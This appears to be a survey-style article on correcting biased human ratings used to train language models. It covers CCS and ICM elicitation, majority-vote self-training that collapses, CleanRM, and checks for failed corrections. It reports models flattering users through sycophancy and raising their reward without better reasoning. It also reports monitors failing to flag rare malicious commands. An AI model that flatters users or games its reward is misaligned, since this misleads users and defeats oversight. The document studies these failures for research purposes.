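Many things that developers want resemble this private taste. A company may want its assistant to add one caveat to medical advice instead of four, or to refuse a type of request that its competitors accept. Pretraining text contains all of these behaviours but doesn't indicate which ones the company prefers. If the developer can put the preference into words, the task description can include it for the model to apply. Otherwise, examples and ratings are the only source of the information, and a developer who discards flawed ratings loses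 it along with the bias.

When ratings reward sycophancy, a model's own judgements may be more reliable about accuracy than about helpfulness. Pretraining text contains a great deal of information about which factual claims are true, which a model can use to judge accuracy. "Helpful" is a looser idea that may include being agreeable, and Yao and colleagues found that pretrained models already defer to claims in the prompt. A developer might therefore get different labels by asking which response is more accurate than by asking which is more helpful. But precise wording may not be enough, since Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that unsupervised elicitation methods often pick the most salient feature of the data over the one the prompt names.

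### Moral judgements

People disagree about moral norms more than about school maths, but pretraining text discusses them constantly, unlike one person's private taste in poems. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to moral questions with four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. On Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements from crowdworkers, ICM's labels matched the crowdworkers' at least 81% of the time with every model. Fine-tuning on those labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human ones.

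Results on a second benchmark, ETHICS, varied with the kind of question. For Mistral 7B, agreement with the human labels rose from 67% to 96% on questions about everyday right and wrong, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian questions, which ask for the more pleasant of two situations. In one pair, a child either giggles during a game of hide and seek or is tired enough to nap. Ordinary text may express such fine judgements less clearly.

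The human labels for ETHICS came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and its creators discarded questions on which annotators disagreed. The high scores therefore show that pretrained models represent widely shared norms of those countries. They provide little evidence about contested questions, where a developer most needs to know whose judgement the labels reflect.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for social bias, using statements that a particular group has a particular human right. ICM's labels failed to affirm the right in 4.1% of cases, compared with 9.85% for chat models and 11.97% for pretrained models without ICM. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the expected answer is always "true" and ICM is prone to giving every example the same label. Some of the statements, such as "women have the right to equal pay", also describe the world as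 it is, so a "false" label may reflect the facts in some countries rather than prejudice.

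## Where label-free correction fails, and what a little clean feedback adds

Labels drawn from a model's own concepts can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction in the model's activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite labels, and Internal Coherence Maximization looks for labels that predict one another. True labels have these properties, but so do labels that track many other features, including what a particular person believes. Without correct labels, a developer may not notice which feature a method has found.

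### Why consistency does not single out truth

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves this for CCS. A classifier can rely on any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. It gives the "Yes" statement a probability of 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and gives the "No" statement the opposite. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the CCS loss are zero, the lowest possible value, even though the classifier ignores what the question asks.

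A second theorem shows that any classifier, however accurate, can be converted into one that gives any other set of answers to the same questions and has exactly the same loss. The conversion replaces each probability p with 1 − p wherever the classifier disagrees with the other answers, so 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 0.9. This holds provided that the loss treats high and low probabilities symmetrically, which requires a small correction to the original formula.

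The theorems show that such classifiers exist, but not that training will find them. In practice, CCS tends to find whatever stands out most in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues asked language models with 11 and 70 billion parameters whether film reviews were positive, and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt. With the largest model, the accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to chance, and in many of the 50 runs it sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

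Adding an opinion to the prompt had a similar effect. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and included "Alice thinks it's positive" or the opposite at random. CCS and two other label-free methods then predicted Alice's opinion accurately, but not the sentiment of the review. However, this prompt made the opinion unusually prominent. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was as clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion. The classifiers may also have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer.

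In another test, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question. Earlier examples showed that she named the topics of texts correctly, except for texts about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs then gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies but stayed accurate on other topics. The other two methods were less affected.

To predict text well, a language model has to represent what many kinds of people believe, including political groups, cultures and followers of various superstitions. These beliefs are largely consistent, so Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency requirements to rule out "Banana" but not the opinions of people like Alice. Burns suggested in 2022 that a model would contain only a few features resembling truth, so a developer could list them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues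 think there are probably many, though they didn't count them in their experiments.

### Three conditions that the usual benchmarks leave out

Most benchmarks for these methods have no feature more salient than truth, about as many true statements as false ones, and a definite answer to every question. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that lack each of these properties, and tested versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared:

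- **Prompting.** The model labels each statement directly, or "bootstraps" by using its earlier labels as worked examples for later ones, as in Shrivastava and colleagues' cheaper alternative to Internal Coherence Maximization.
- **Label-free classifiers.** These include CCS and principal component analysis (PCA), which takes the direction along which the activations for "Yes" and "No" statements differ most.
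- **Easy-to-hard generalization.** A classifier trains on correct labels for simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then labels the hard cases.

**Salient features.** The researchers took school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a sentence in which a professor agreed with a randomly chosen one. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion did more harm because it is more salient to the model.

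Naming the intended feature in the prompt didn't reliably produce labels for that feature. In one set of political statements, accuracy was unrelated to political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were factually correct, every method except one kind of ensemble still gave labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. On comments from news sites, asking which comments were sexually explicit usually produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. A developer who asks which answer is more accurate may therefore still get labels that reflect which answer agrees with the user.

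**Unbalanced data.** CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for the "No" statements. If every claim in the training set is true, every "Yes" statement is true and every "No" statement is false, so the subtraction should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse when all the maths solutions in training were correct. Surprisingly, they did at least as well as on balanced data when all the solutions were incorrect.

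The researchers also used sequences of computer commands, some safe and some malicious. Results were already poor when the training data was balanced, partly because the methods picked up features such as length. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used those sequences achieved an AUC above 0.75 at ranking safe sequences above malicious ones (guessing gives 0.5). A developer looking for rare misconduct will have similarly unbalanced data, because most of the examples will be harmless.

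**Questions without a definite answer.** The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to happen. A good method would give the maths solutions very high or very low scores and the political claims scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this as

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores, with both sets weighted equally).

This measure is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and approaches 100% if the political scores cluster near the average maths score. Every method without correct labels for the task scored below 60%. If both sets have the same average, even 60% means the political scores spread 82% as widely as the maths scores. Some of these methods still ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUC above 0.8, so good performance on answerable questions didn't show that a method would recognize unanswerable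 ones. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, adds that bootstrapping ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers correct.

### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to combine many classifiers, in the hope that at least some of them tracked the truth. They took 128 or 256 directions, random or from PCA, and added each to an ensemble as a classifier, one at a time. A classifier that agreed with the current ensemble on more than half the examples got a weight of 1, and any other got −1. This removes scattered errors, but because it counts agreement as evidence of truth, it also favours a salient feature that many of the classifiers share.

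The other remedy added correct labels for the easy number comparisons. In one version, a classifier was trained on the CCS loss for the hard cases and on correct labels for the easy ones. In another, the classifiers in an ensemble were weighted according to their AUC on the easy cases, so one with an AUC of 0.9 got about 20 times the weight of one with an AUC of 0.6.

Neither remedy worked reliably. Ensembles of PCA directions avoided labelling the statements about politics by their political leaning, but failed on the news comments. These experiments didn't cover fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, and the models had to answer without reasoning first, so other methods might do better. Some of the data was also artificial, with such a strong contrast between maths and politics that CCS learned to tell the two datasets apart.

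### Training on the model's own majority vote

A model can also supply its own reward. In majority-vote training, it answers each question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a standard version of this method on five small models and six benchmarks. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 model-benchmark combinations and fell in four, and training collapsed before the end in the other three. In the largest of the four drops, accuracy on a set of maths questions fell from 39.5% to 10.9%.

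Taking a majority vote over more samples helps only if the model's most common answer is right. On a yes-or-no question that the model answers correctly 40% of the time, a single answer is wrong 60% of the time. The majority answer among 11 samples is wrong about 75% of the time, and among 101 samples about 98%. The size of the majority doesn't reveal the error, because a wrong answer can win by as much as a right one. Wang and colleagues conclude that identifying such errors generally requires outside information.

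In the running example, the base policy agrees with a false belief in 30% of its answers, so a majority vote would favour correcting the user. But if biased ratings have already raised agreement to 54%, the vote would favour agreement and training would increase it further. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop, in which rewarding a wrong answer makes it more common in the next vote. It reports that wrong majorities are much more common on harder questions, where good human labels are likely to be scarce too.

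Several studies have found that majority-vote training helps at first and then fails. Shafayat and colleagues reported this in 2025, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), Ye, Zhang and colleagues found that as performance collapsed, the model began giving the same final answer to every question in a batch. They argue that the model can raise its reward by making common answers more likely, without improving the reasoning behind them.

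They try to prevent this by excluding the final answer from the training update, so that training acts only on the reasoning. For Qwen2.5-7B, this gave an average score of 43.3% across nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for ordinary majority voting and 43.9% for training on correct answers. For methods that collapsed late in training, Ye and colleagues reported the version of the model that did best on a validation set, a choice that a developer without correct answers couldn't have made.

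*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why the method can work despite many wrong votes. Each training update sums the changes computed from hundreds of questions. If errors on different questions push the model in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel. A hundred unrelated errors of equal size add up to about ten times one error, rather than the hundred times they would reach if they shared a direction.

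The table compares several rewards on the same answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A similarity of 1 means that the expected update points the same way as an update based on correct labels, and a negative value means that it points away from that update. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

| Reward | Share of answers with a wrong reward | Similarity to the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
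| Correct labels, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Correct labels, flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Correct labels, flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

The pattern of the errors therefore mattered much more than their number. A preference for agreement would presumably act like the length-based rule, since it favours the same kind of answer on every prompt.

Training on correct labels gave a better final result than training on majority votes, even though the updates at each step were nearly identical. Over 20 steps, the share of problems a larger model got right in most of its answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes and to 84.5% with correct labels. Wilson and colleagues found that errors built up across steps slightly faster than unrelated errors would. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces collapse in longer training to a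 direction of change shared across problems. Removing that direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back.

### Using a few correct labels to correct the rest

Correct labels can show where the flawed ones tend to go wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use them to estimate how likely raters are to misjudge each response. In their setting, raters mark single responses as good or bad. For a response x, μ(x) is the chance that raters mark it bad if it is really good, and ν(x) is the chance that they mark it good if it is really bad. The method has three steps:

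1. A small neural network estimates both rates for every response. The method then converts each rating r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into a corrected value, (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).
2. The method compares the corrected ratings with a small set of correct ones. It finds the cheapest way to match the two sets, where a match costs more if the responses or their labels differ more. The network adjusts its estimates to reduce the total cost.
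3. The reward model trains on all the flawed ratings, using Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss with a separate pair of error rates for each response.

Suppose raters mark 40% of bad flattering answers as good, but only 10% of good ones as bad. For a flattering answer rated good, the corrected loss is 1.2 times the loss for "good" minus 0.2 times the loss for "bad". For one rated bad, it is 1.8 times the loss for "bad" minus 0.8 times the loss for "good". The bad rating gets more weight because raters rarely give it to a good flattering answer.

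In the experiments, 5% of the training data had correct labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the correct labels that the reward model's predictions account for. R² is negative when the predictions are worse than always guessing the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed ratings, uncorrected | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Best method without clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
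| Best earlier method with clean labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, though some other methods had a lower average absolute error. Its R² on HelpSteer fell to 0.100 when it used a single error rate for all responses instead of estimating separate rates. Language models trained with its reward model also did better on safety tests. On HarmBench, Qwen3-8B scored 0.794, compared with 0.665 when the reward model had learned from uncorrected ratings.

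The clean labels added less than these gains suggest, because the best method without them had already achieved 75% to 89% of CleanRM's improvement in R². The researchers created the errors artificially, at rates based on another reward model's predictions, and treated the datasets' original ratings as correct, so the results don't show how well CleanRM would remove a bias already in those ratings. Getting correct labels for 5% of the training data can still be a lot of work, since a dataset of 60,000 ratings would need 3,000 of them. On UltraFeedback, however, the gains levelled off at about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the training data.

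### Many poor labels or a few good ones

A developer with a fixed budget can often buy either many poor labels or a few good ones, a choice Mallen and Belrose examined in 2024. The better choice depends on the kind of error. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, but raters systematically put the figure at 55%. More ratings won't remove that 5-point error. An estimate from 100 correct labels has a standard error of 5 points, so it is about as accurate as one from unlimited ratings. If the raters were off by only 1 point, matching their accuracy would take 2,500 correct labels.

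Combining the clean labels with the raters' judgments can be better still. The developer has the raters judge the same 100 answers, estimates their average error, and subtracts it from their result on a much larger set. If the raters wrongly pass 7.5% of all answers and wrongly fail 2.5%, this reduces the standard error from 5 points to about 3. The correction is only as accurate as the 100 answers are representative of the rest.

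Training a model usually takes far more information than estimating one number, so the amount of data can matter more. For example, Wen and colleagues' 5,000 label-free comparisons outperformed 512 human labels.

Easy cases are usually the simplest to label correctly. Hase and colleagues studied training on them in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), and easy-to-hard methods have since done well on a range of benchmarks. Canavan and colleagues got mixed results. Their easy-to-hard classifier had learned only from number comparisons, yet with the 70-billion-parameter model it separated safe from malicious commands with an AUC of 0.87. The lack of malicious examples didn't affect it, because it didn't train on the commands at all. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUC was only 0.67. When used to identify which political statements were true, the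 easy-to-hard classifier also followed political leaning.

Easy labels can't distinguish between features that coincide on easy cases. For simple number comparisons, the true answer is also the one that most people believe and that a rater would approve. A classifier could learn to track truth, common belief or rater approval and get every training example right. The labels would be more useful if they included easy questions on which these features differ, such as simple sums where the user confidently proposes a wrong answer.

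### Checking a correction without the answers

When nobody has correct labels, a failed correction can look like a successful one. The labels may still be consistent, and in majority-vote training the reward can rise without the model's reasoning improving. Human review may not catch the failure either. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones they miss. Their subject is AI-written safety research, but the same reasoning applies to models trained on flawed ratings.

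**Injected biases.** Developers can test a correction by adding a known bias to the data and checking whether the correction removes it. Failing this test can expose a bad correction, but passing is weaker evidence that the correction works, because the injected bias may be easier to remove than the real one. Canavan and colleagues' methods mostly worked with extra punctuation but failed when a professor gave an opinion. An injected bias should be at least as salient as the one the developer is worried about.

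A version of this test needs no correct answers. The developer changes only the professor's opinion and counts how many labels change. If a label changes with the opinion, it can't depend on the truth alone. But a label that stays the same may still be wrong, since it could depend on length, political leaning or something else the developer didn't vary.

**Known answers.** The developer can also include cases that resemble the hard ones but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest questions that experts can judge but ordinary raters can't, and completed research projects whose results are too recent to be in the model's training data. If a method gets 100 out of 100 such cases right, its error rate on cases of that kind is probably below 3%, at 95% confidence. That figure doesn't cover questions that are too hard even for experts. It also becomes unreliable if the developer repeatedly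 uses the same cases to choose between methods, as the Claude agents did when they searched for better weak-to-strong training.

**Agreement between methods.** If two methods are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on 68%:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Farquhar and colleagues made this comparison for CCS and PCA. CCS uses a consistency rule and PCA doesn't, but in every case they agreed more often than unrelated methods with the same accuracy would have. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. The calculation requires knowing each method's accuracy, so a developer without correct labels couldn't do it.

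Methods can agree and still be wrong, just as biased raters can, and they are especially likely to share errors if they use the same language model, training data or raters. When methods disagree on a question that has a definite answer, at least one of them must be wrong. A small budget for correct labels is well spent on the questions where methods disagree, along with a random sample of those where they all agree.
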